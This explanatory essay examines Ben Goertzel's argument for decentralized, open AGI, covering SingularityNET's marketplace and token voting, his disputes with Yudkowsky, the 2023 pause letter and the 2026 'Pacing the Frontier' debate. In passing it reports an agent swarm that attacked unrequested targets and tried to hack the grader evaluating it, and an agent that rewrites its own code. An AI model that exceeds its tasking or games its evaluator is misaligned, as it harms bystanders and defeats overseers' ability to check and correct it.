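# Ben Goertzel's case for decentralized, open AGI as the safer path

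## How Goertzel came to favour decentralized AGI, 1993 to 2022

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and reason across most tasks at least as well as a person. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1990, founded his first AI company in New York in 1997, and by 2000 was running Webmind, a company there that worked on both AGI and commercial software. In 2005 he published an edited book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, which helped give the field its name, and he has organized a yearly AGI research conference since 2006. In 2008 he and colleagues started OpenCog, an AGI project that is open source, meaning anyone may read and change the code. He was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made the humanoid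 robot Sophia. Other AI researchers accused the company of overselling Sophia's abilities. Since 2017 his main venture has been SingularityNET, a network for buying and selling AI services. It relies on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers.

Goertzel's case for decentralization starts with the owner of the first AGI, who chooses the tasks it learns from and the goals it serves. Those early choices may stay with it as it grows more capable. *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives one company's profit and one military's success as examples of goals too narrow for such a system. On this view, ownership by one firm or one army is dangerous even if the engineers do their work well. Goertzel's remedy is AGI that runs on many computers with many owners and is governed by its participants, with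 no single controller. He expects thousands or millions of people with different interests to be much less likely to give it a narrow and destructive purpose.

In Cointelegraph's *‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*, an interview from a cryptocurrency conference in Toronto, Goertzel says he came to this view between 1993 and 1995. He says he wrote his first decentralized AI code soon afterwards, in a test version of Java. His model was the internet, which had no centre at the time, and it seemed natural to him that AI should have none either. He admits he did not foresee that Google, Facebook and Tencent would copy much of the internet into their own data centres. He concludes that AGI has to be decentralized from the start, because a network that begins open can still come under the control of a few companies.

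The dates rest on his own memory. The motives he recalls from the 1990s are the shape of the early internet and a wish to "make anarchism real in cyberspace", which have little to do with safety. That wish also led him and his friends to consider digital money, which they dropped as too slow and expensive. The argument about narrow goals is easier to find in later statements. SingularityNET (2019) wrote in the second version of its white paper that the benefits of AI should not go only to a small set of powerful institutions. In an interview with DL News, Goertzel added a second model, Linux, the free operating system that programmers around the world maintain together, and described AGI as a similar global commons. He thinks the comparison also applies to safety, since open-source software is often more secure than closed software.

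### How SingularityNET works

SingularityNET is a marketplace where, according to its developer wiki, AI developers publish services that anyone with an internet connection can use. Users pay in the network's own token, a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. The token was first called AGI and later AGIX.

Suppose a programmer in Nairobi has a model that translates legal contracts from Swahili into English, and a law firm in London needs forty pages translated. The programmer puts the model on her own server and lists it in the Registry, the network's public catalogue. The Registry is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that follows fixed rules. The firm finds the listing and deposits tokens in a second smart contract, the Multi-Party Escrow, which holds the payment for both sides. The firm's software then sends the pages to the programmer's server. A helper program there,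 which Mindplex's *SingularityNET (AGIX)* likens to an assistant, handles the payment and the smart contracts, so the programmer doesn't have to build that into her model. The model translates the pages and returns them, and the programmer collects her tokens.

SingularityNET uses the blockchain only to help users find services, handle payments and track reputations, while the AI models run elsewhere, as Mafrur (2025) explains in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, a review of ten such projects. Every transaction on Ethereum, the blockchain on which the network began, costs a fee, so SingularityNET uses "state channels", in which buyer and seller keep a running tally between themselves and record only the result on the chain.

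Services can also buy from each other. If some of the forty pages were scans, the translation service could call a text-recognition service and pay it without any person stepping in. SingularityNET hopes that, in the long run, such chains will grow more sophisticated until something like general intelligence emerges from them.

The current marketplace is far from that hope. Mafrur finds that many token projects copy the structure of an ordinary centralized AI service, add token payments and voting, and offer little that is new. The criticism has force in the example above, where the law firm still depends on one programmer's model on one server, and the network has decentralized only the service listings and payments.

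### Who votes on changes

Token holders vote on large decisions, with oversight from the SingularityNET Foundation, which leads the project. Each token carries one vote, so a person with a million tokens outweighs nine hundred people with a thousand each, and anyone with enough money can buy more votes. In organizations that vote this way, a few large holders often decide the result while most others don't vote. One vote per token is an awkward rule for a project that exists to keep AGI out of the hands of the rich and powerful, because a corporation could buy enough tokens to control the vote even though it could not buy the network outright.

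The fullest account of the rules comes from inside. SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint* is a 2024 document whose main authors were members of an elected Supervisory Council, its task force and a Foundation employee. It describes a plan from 2019 that gave token holders more say in stages:

| Period | What token holders decide | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | Minor changes | 51% |
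| Years 3 and 4 | Major changes | 51% |
| Year 5 | Major changes | 65% |

The higher threshold makes it harder for one large holder to force a change through, but it also lets anyone who casts more than 35% of the votes block a proposal alone.

The council was at least as worried about the Foundation as about large holders. Only the Foundation could call a vote, and it decided which wallets qualified and what type of voting to use. Token holders could accept or reject a proposal but could not amend it or put forward their own. In April 2024, for example, they voted on merging the token with those of two other projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. The Foundation had negotiated the merger in private and announced it before calling the vote, and the combined body's constitution was not to be published until voting ended. The council publicly opposed the Foundation's position and lost. The Artificial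 Superintelligence Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?*, written for token holders before the ballot, confirms that the rule was still one token, one vote.

One of SingularityNET's two partial answers to the problem of large holders is a form of quadratic voting, which it uses for grants from its Deep Funding programme. In quadratic voting, voting power usually grows with the square root of a holding, so someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes and someone with 100 tokens has 10. The method fails if people can divide their tokens among several wallets, because 10,000 tokens spread evenly over 100 wallets would yield 1,000 votes. It also needs enough voters, but the SingularityNET council counted only about 100 wallets taking part and thought it likely that teams competing for the money were voting among themselves.

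According to *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024), SingularityNET was working on a more ambitious answer, "proof of reputation", to replace simple voting. AI agents would rank one another, and their reputations would count towards influence and rewards. This would shift some power from people who merely hold tokens to those whose agents score well. It might work, though a firm with many agents would have an incentive to make them rank one another highly. At the time of the merger vote, the system had not replaced simple voting.

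Votes on tokens and grants also don't cover how to build the AGI, the decision that matters most to Goertzel's thesis. The council reported that the Foundation did the core research itself, including work on Hyperon, the AGI design of Goertzel's team, and that the other parts of the organization had no input. It accepted this as suitable for a young project. It was much more critical on safety, saying that the organization spent almost nothing on it and that neither open code nor a blockchain could substitute for including the people AGI will affect. By Goertzel's own test of who sets the early goals, SingularityNET was still a centralized developer in 2024, though it planned to change that.

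### The dispute with the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and the best-known advocate of the view that AGI will probably kill everyone, came to think that it would make little difference who owned AGI. He and Goertzel have argued about this since the turn of the century. By Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think hard about making AGI safe. On the same visit he showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel still regards this as a contradiction, but someone can consistently believe that AGI would be deadly if built carelessly and want to build it carefully himself. That position does, however, call for a trusted few to build AGI, which Goertzel's thesis warns against.

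The two were on good enough terms that Yudkowsky wrote a chapter in the 2005 book and Goertzel became research director of Yudkowsky's organization, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2010, Goertzel linked the job to 2008, when the Institute and his company Novamente together gave OpenCog its first funding. He has since placed it in the early 2000s, but the 2010 account is much closer to the events. OpenCog was the only research he directed there, and he gave up the title after the Institute decided that the project no longer fitted its work.

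The disagreement became public in October 2010 with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). Readers sympathetic to the Institute had filled the comments on Goertzel's blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief behind these comments, that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he had never seen a clear argument for "highly likely", so he put one together himself from things he had heard and read.

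His reconstruction has four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. He called this "reasonably plausible" but was not convinced. The second is that human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into something with no respect for them. He doubted this because human values have already changed a great deal and taken many forms without collapsing. The third is a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself and quickly becomes a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Goertzel thought this possible but very unlikely before some system had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. The fourth is that a hard takeoff from any design without a proof of safety would very probably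 end badly for humans. He had no firm estimate of how likely this was, and said that getting one would require experiments with early AGIs.

Goertzel mainly argues that being unable to rule out extinction does not make it almost certain, because each uncertain step in the argument lowers the total probability. Someone who sees a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 50% chance that such a takeoff would be fatal, arrives at 25% for that route. The reasoning is sound and defeats the claim of near-certainty, but it is much less reassuring about OpenCog. A 25% chance of killing everyone would be an appalling risk to take, and Goertzel declines to estimate the odds, so he has not shown that they are small.

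The 2010 post does not include the argument most often linked to this dispute, that real AGIs will not be random minds, which Goertzel made in full in the 2025 reply. He wrote there that picking a mind at random would be bizarre and difficult, and that people will build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This is a good answer to anyone who reasons from the sheer number of possible minds, but it does not address the fragility premise, which is that even roughly human values in an AGI will not be close enough. The main disagreement is over how much error in an AGI's values people could survive. Goertzel's evidence on this is the adaptability of human culture, which is suggestive at best when the thing adapting is a machine.

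The Institute's wording was more moderate than Goertzel's label for it, the "Scary Idea". *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with several points of agreement listed by Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, including that humanity was on a risky course in general. The two discussed the argument that human-level AI would have a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI, and that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" could destroy everything people value, whereas a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Goertzel found the second part, about the intelligence explosion, almost obvious. That such an explosion *could* destroy everything is a much weaker claim than the Scary Idea, and once Goertzel had accepted it, the remaining disagreement was mostly about what to do.

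The Institute wanted a theory of safe AGI before anyone built an AGI. Goertzel thought a proof of safety was probably unattainable, because nobody can turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal and any AGI that runs on realistic hardware will be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying both their ethics and their thinking. Humanity would then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over it. Someone who believes in sudden takeoffs would object that these simple AGIs might become far more advanced before anyone could study them.

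Ownership by a company or an army plays no part in Goertzel's 2010 argument. He worried most at that time about "nasty humans taking early-stage AGIs and using them for massive destruction", a risk that open code would seem to increase, and an AGI Nanny would hardly be decentralized. But he already wanted the work to proceed in the open and thought it pointless to ask researchers to stop, writing that "the race is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress".

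## The 2023 pause letter and later calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Goertzel had dismissed this kind of request in 2010. The Institute wrote that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. It wanted researchers to use the pause to make AI safer and easier to interpret, and it did not ask them to stop most other AI work. More than 50,000 people signed the letter within two months.

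Hardly any of the early signatories who replied to Struckman and Kupiec (2023) expected a pause. Their paper for an MIT course, *Why They're Worried*, drew on 37 replies to 143 emails, including 21 interviews. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told them that he had signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Most of the group did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Their worries included disinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and they wanted to alert regulators and the public. Some also hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious in a market where none trusted its competitors to slow down too. The sample is small and consists of people who chose to reply, so it may not represent all 50,000 signatories, but it does show that people often signed for reasons other than support for the pause itself.

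Yoshua Bengio, a neural-network pioneer and prominent signatory, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that it was technically wrong to say GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He feared what people would do with such tools, especially in politics, and he saw companies giving up caution and openness as competition grew after ChatGPT's release. He also warned that powerful AI could concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries, which is very close to Goertzel's worry. Bengio proposed regulation, public funding and eventually international treaties like those on nuclear weapons. He admitted there was only a slim hope of persuading the companies to slow down.

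### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel did not sign the 2023 pause letter. In *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, an essay published that April, he accepted that most signatories were sincerely worried, and he too disliked the way OpenAI was releasing its models. But he thought a pause was the wrong response, and gave several arguments that are hard to reconcile with each other.

Much of his case depends on the claim that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, cannot become AGI. LLMs learn to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. Goertzel says an LLM answers a request by finding similar requests in its memory of the web and combining the results. The web covers so much that this looks like general intelligence, but the model cannot go far beyond its training data. An LLM trained on music up to 1900 might combine West African rhythms with classical harmony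 into a kind of "polyrhythmic Mozart", but it would never invent jazz. He thought LLMs could be useful parts of a larger design such as Hyperon, which adds logic and evolutionary methods. He put the dangers of LLMs on their own at roughly the level of Reddit or TikTok. In his view, a pause would therefore stop a useful product without stopping a dangerous AGI.

He also argued that a technology with mixed effects should be banned only when the danger is clear. He based this on the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which places a high value on the freedom to innovate and holds that anyone who would restrict it should count the benefits lost as well as the harms avoided. Bengio invoked the rival precautionary principle, which favours holding back when a serious harm is possible but uncertain. As Goertzel read the proactionary principle, a government could ban a 3D printer made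 for printing bombs from kitchen ingredients, but not general-purpose printers, even though some can print guns. By that standard, he found the letter's questions about propaganda, jobs and loss of control far too weak to justify an emergency stop.

More's wording supports him less than he suggests. It calls for measures in proportion to "the probability and magnitude of impacts", so a modest chance of enormous harm could justify considerable restriction, and six months without larger models is fairly mild. Waiting for a clear danger also works best when people can learn from their mistakes. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, signed the letter partly because he thought people might have only one chance to get something right with AI.

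Goertzel's argument about rivals is stronger. If American companies slowed down, he wrote, China could fairly easily overtake them, and whoever paused would lose the chance to guide the technology. He quoted the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who expected a moratorium to hide the labs' work from the public and leave the most powerful AI with "the most secretive and paranoid of power-seekers". This is a good objection to a pause by a few companies, but it has less force against an enforceable agreement that covers everyone. Bengio hoped for such an agreement, though nobody had one to offer in 2023.

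Goertzel also doubted that six months would change who profits from AI. He expected Big Tech to keep taking innovations that others had made for free or with public money, and he did not expect its executives to use the pause to arrange an income for workers in poor countries whose jobs AI had eliminated. He was probably right, but this only shows that a pause is not enough, and many of the signatories would have agreed with that.

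Goertzel's last argument is that delaying AGI would let people die whom it could have saved. He wrote that about 130,000 people die every day from diseases related to ageing, and that even a slightly superhuman AGI could prevent many of those deaths. He quoted the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who said there may be a 10% probability that people will die if they build AGI, but a 100% probability if they don't. Bach was comparing building AGI with never building it, whereas the letter asked for a delay. Suppose the pause would have put AGI back by a full six months, and that AGI would end all deaths from ageing at once. About 24 million people, or 0.3% of the eight billion alive, would then die because of the delay. The pause would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.6%, even without counting future generations.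 Nobody knows whether six months of safety research could achieve that, but the required reduction is small.

Goertzel proposed instead that open, democratically run AGI projects "move faster than Big Tech". He offered SingularityNET and its sister projects as a place to do this, but admitted that decentralized networks can also foster chaos and destruction, as much of the blockchain world had shown. The plan would add another competitor to the race, with far less money than the companies it has to beat. If it lost to one of them, the first AGI would be the corporate kind he warns against.

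In the same essay, Goertzel writes that pausing LLM training would slow progress towards AGI but not block the path to it. Both can be true, because a better LLM could be a useful part of an AGI without being a necessary one. He also allows that a pause could speed up progress if companies moved their engineers to better kinds of AGI research, though he thinks companies would more likely have the engineers pursue quick profits.

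Goertzel's argument that a pause would do nothing for safety depends on the delay being small, but his argument about the progress and lives that would be lost depends on it being large. A delay long enough to lose millions of lives would also give safety researchers that much more time. By his own account, a pause would probably have slowed AGI somewhat, which is what many of its supporters wanted.

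### Language models since 2023

Goertzel said LLMs had strong limitations in real inventive creativity, highly novel situations, and long chains of careful original reasoning. He was almost certain that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would still be unable to make large creative leaps beyond their training data. By September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and his forecast looked poor.

Some of the evidence comes from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must work out the goal and the rules without verbal instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also used fewer actions than the median human. A system that could only look up similar cases and combine them should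 have done badly.

Mathematics is a good test of the other two abilities because nobody can look up a proof that does not yet exist, and a single false step can ruin a long argument. In 2026 OpenAI researchers told Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, that an internal model had produced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This result would settle one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. anaguma (2024) relayed Buckmaster's account on the forum LessWrong in *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that has run since 2024.

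Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the same problem with the help of AI tools from both companies. They had also released computer-checked proofs for related problems. Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If so, some of the invention was human, and the case is weaker evidence against Goertzel. Even then, turning two specialists' drafts into a proof of that importance would be much more than a modest variation on known work.

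Goertzel's essay also repeats a challenge from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to train an LLM only on text from before a certain year and show that it can discover a scientific principle found later. Both men doubted that an LLM could do it. Asking an LLM for a proof that nobody had when its training ended is much the same test with a recent cut-off date, though a theorem is not quite a scientific principle, and the test would be invalid if the model had access to drafts of the proof.

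Goertzel wrote that his forecast for GPT-5 and GPT-6 would not apply if OpenAI built "radically different sorts of cognitive architectures" and put them under the "GPT" label. Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% suggests that the software around a model now matters a great deal, so someone could argue that the whole system is no longer just an LLM. But software that preserves a model's reasoning is very different from Hyperon's mixture of logic and evolution. The exception also does little to support his case against the pause, because the letter covered training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its architecture.

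### Amodei's proposal and Goertzel's answer

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories accepted that no lab could slow down alone without losing ground to rivals, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Goertzel starts from the same premise, but the signatories concluded that governments should create a framework for everyone.

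OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. In 2023 he had criticized the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023).

The subject reached a much larger public on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

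Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

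He agrees with Goertzel that a pause made little sense in 2023, though for a different reason. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and he compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show a great deal about what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to halt training. His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

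- AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though more cautiously. The White House pushed back. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be even harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

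Goertzel (2026) answered Amodei's essay two days later in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, which concedes more than he did in 2023. He calls much of what the company leaders say reasonable: the industry is proceeding without adequate care, much is uncertain, and the risks are real. He also thinks the warnings this time come from practical people who work on real AI systems. This is a considerable change for someone who had compared the threat from LLMs to Reddit. But he rejects the leaders' account of themselves. He thinks their sincere worry is mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism, and his title implies that Amodei designed the slowdown to fail.

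Goertzel argues that evolution gave people some motives that serve themselves and others that serve their group. These mostly aligned in small bands but conflict much more in a society of millions, and people hide the conflict from themselves with flattering stories about why they act. On this account, Amodei can fully believe his warning while it also serves his company.

Goertzel then describes evil as a dynamic that can arise in any person, company or nation, not as a type of person. In his account, every mind has drives to preserve its identity and to go beyond what it has been, and it stays healthy while both remain within limits. Too much self-protection makes it rigid, and too much self-transformation makes it grandiose. A struggle with others over limited resources is the usual cause of imbalance. Goertzel says he has lost this balance himself more than once. He concludes that the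 lesson is less about getting AGI into the right hands than about these dynamics, which exist in everyone.

This is a better basis for decentralization than distrust of particular companies, since on this view any single owner could go wrong under pressure. But it also supports Amodei's argument, because if competition for limited resources makes companies grandiose, an agreement that eases the competition should improve their behaviour, and a plan to outrun Big Tech should worsen it. A theory about Amodei's motives also doesn't show whether his evidence is good, since agents that attack the wrong targets are just as dangerous if the person warning about them has shares in an AI company.

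Other critics also suspected self-interest but did not share Goertzel's remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed to slow down. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself, and argued that regulation can change which uses of a technology make money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Amodei's own essay gives the suspicion some support, since it says that coordinated pacing would let the leading developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Developers of smaller and open projects might reasonably read this as a promise that the leaders will stay ahead.

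Goertzel was harsher the next day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before joining the labs. The movement tries to do the most good by careful calculation, and many of its members worry about AI. Goertzel presents the resignation as part of an organized media campaign, although he grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Even if he is right about the campaign, a person who was worried before taking the job may still have seen good reasons for worry once inside. Such a campaign also would not explain the 1,200 signatures in July.

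Anthropic's later conduct is a better test of whether the slowdown was meant to fail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he proposed a law with speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic began to apply a version of it to itself. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That counts against Goertzel's charge, but not heavily, because the 14 days fall well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law, and investors did not punish the company for its restraint. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on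 the news.

Amodei also answers the argument that whoever slows down falls behind. He says that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can also hold China back in other ways, such as export controls on chips. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this, despite finding Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". In 2023, Goertzel left out the possibility that a country could give up some of its lead and still stay ahead.

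## The Panama summit of 2024 and Goertzel's dates for human-level AGI

Goertzel's alternative to a pause was for open projects to reach AGI before the large companies did. In October 2023, six months after his essay against the pause letter, he used his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, to announce a conference on making AGI beneficial. The Beneficial AGI Summit and Unconference took place at the Hilton in Panama City from 27 February to 1 March 2024, with a free video stream. SingularityNET organized it with TrueAGI, another company Goertzel led, according to *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference* (2023) by The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. The think tank was one of the sponsors, and its director and a board member sat on the organizing committee.

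The first two days were for talks and panels. The last two were an "unconference", in which participants choose the topics and run the sessions. The Beneficial AGI Summit's *Agenda* lists speakers including the economist Robin Hanson, the science-fiction writer David Brin, and both Max More and Joscha Bach, whose ideas Goertzel had used against the pause. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, was on the panel about risks and benefits. The panel on decentralized technology was more sympathetic to Goertzel. Its moderator and one of its five panellists worked for SingularityNET, and two more ran companies sponsoring the event.

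*From AGI to BGI* (Wood and Angelica, 2024), the fullest account of the debates, also comes from SingularityNET's own circle. David Wood, who advised SingularityNET and spoke at the summit, wrote it with an editor at Mindplex, the magazine that published it. It explains that Goertzel's yearly AGI conferences had mostly been about which hardware, software and data could produce AGI. The Panama organizers wanted to discuss which designs would produce an AGI that is good for people and other sentient beings, and they counted the relationships between the people involved as part of the design. So they began to speak of "beneficial general intelligence", or BGI. The name caught on among Goertzel's own projects, but in 2026 the heads of the big AI companies were still talking about AGI.

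In his opening talk, Goertzel borrowed the term "d/acc" from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and Goertzel read the "d" as both "defend" and "decentralize". He wanted to build beneficial AGI quickly, guard against its misuse, and keep it out of the hands of any single ruler or small group of companies. Wood and Angelica write that participants liked both words but were very unsure what they implied. The two aims can conflict, because protecting people from someone who misuses an open AGI may require an authority that can switch it off, which a network without a controller lacks.

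Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, planned to raise a problem he called "second order alignment". Laws and markets help people cooperate, and so far these have depended on human minds. If AI does this work better, people have good reason to hand over more and more of it, even when the AI does exactly what they want. Human autonomy may eventually become unnecessary. Decentralization offers little protection, since many separate owners could each hand over control for the same reasons a single owner would.

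Other speakers were pessimistic about governments. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project was finding it hard to interest the United Nations in AGI, and SingularityNET's Janet Adams thought laws against harmful AI had achieved little so far. A panel on ethics disagreed about whether the traditional moral theories were a good place to start.

Wood and Angelica describe a strong wish to keep talking at the end of the summit, but no joint decision. SingularityNET later started BGI Nexus, a community programme that funds projects. It also held a second summit in Istanbul in October 2025, where Goertzel and More defended the proactionary principle against Wood and the futurist Gregory Stock, according to Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025).

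### Hyperon and the ASI Alliance

Goertzel came to Panama with a plan to run Hyperon on a decentralized network that no company or state would own. In *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, an interview with Koetsier shortly before the summit, he compared this network to the internet. He said that some big companies own more of the internet than most people do, but none owns enough to shut it down alone.

Hyperon uses different methods for different kinds of thinking. To write an original scientific paper, for example, it would use an LLM for background knowledge. An evolutionary program would produce new hypotheses by altering and combining old ones and keeping the best. A logic program would then check, over many steps, whether the conclusion follows from the premises. All three work on the same knowledge graph, a store of facts and the links between them, so each can use the others' results. Goertzel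 guessed that the technology behind LLMs might make up about 20% of a finished AGI.

Goertzel's team argued in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) that human-level AGI has too many interdependent parts for a simple design to achieve it. The team also developed MeTTa, a programming language for programs that can rewrite themselves.

Later in March 2024, SingularityNET joined Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Its goal, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), is to build the world's largest independent, open-source foundation for AI research, with a focus on decentralized superintelligence. After the April votes, the members merged their tokens by letting holders of SingularityNET's and Ocean's tokens exchange them for Fetch.ai's at fixed rates, rather than by creating a new token, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with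 Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

Ocean, a founding member, left the alliance in October 2025 with immediate effect, saying it needed independent control of its token. Forkast reports that Ocean blamed pressure from Fetch.ai and that the members had found it difficult to combine their technologies.

The token also fell far short of its predicted value. In *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), Fetch.ai predicted a combined value of $7.5 billion. Shapira said in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate on the podcast *Doom Debates*, that the token was worth $541 million in May 2026, about 93% less. The drop may have several causes, including Ocean's departure, but SingularityNET pays developers from a reserve of tokens, so a lower price leaves it less to spend on research.

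Goertzel told Shapira that Hyperon had made more progress. His team had spent three years on software to run it at large scale, which "now basically works", and was moving about twenty years of prototypes onto it. Forkast described the alliance's own blockchain, ASI:Chain, as still a test network for developers, and Goertzel hoped to launch it around the end of 2026. Cointelegraph reported that SingularityNET had also put $53 million into a supercomputer for decentralized AGI.

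The result that excited Goertzel most was OmegaClaw, an AI agent that combines an ordinary LLM with Hyperon's knowledge graph. The graph records what the agent did and why, so the agent remembers its users and its own mistakes. When a user suggests an improvement, the agent can rewrite its own code during the conversation. Early versions sometimes disabled themselves this way, so the agent now tests each change on a copy first. Goertzel said it was the first time in his AGI research that he had gotten far more ability out of a system than he thought he was putting in.

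Goertzel admitted that OmegaClaw was not yet AGI and that its advantages might not show up on benchmarks. Those advantages also depended on the LLM and the internet. In the same debate he described a similar approach at the big companies, which surround their LLMs with memory, code interpreters and proof checkers. OmegaClaw is therefore modest evidence for combining methods, but no evidence that Hyperon is ahead.

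Goertzel nevertheless said of his large competitors, "I think I can get there before these guys", and his plan depends on doing so. He was setting up OpenBGI, an organization with a for-profit and a nonprofit half, because the work needed more computing power and people. He wants the agreements between the halves to stop the business side from crushing the nonprofit once AGI exists. The code will be open, but investors will own part of the organization doing the work, and in that respect OpenBGI is closer to the companies he criticizes than to the internet.

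### The forecasts

Goertzel was predicting AGI long before the Panama summit. Around 2007 he gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Shapira suggested that he had been a decade early, Goertzel answered that humanity had not tried. He has a point, since the largest companies began to spend heavily on AGI only after ChatGPT, but the condition makes his forecast very hard to disprove.

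In 2023, his team noted in the Hyperon paper that forecasts of human-level AI within "some single-digit number of years" were no longer so unusual. His own later forecasts are more specific:

| When and where | Forecast | In calendar years | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, Koetsier | Three to eight years | 2027 to 2032 | The general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day" |
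| March 2024, Panama | Three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | 2027 to 2032 | Human-level AGI |
| 2025, Cointelegraph | One to three years | 2026 to 2028 | AGI that can "think and generalize beyond its training and programming" |
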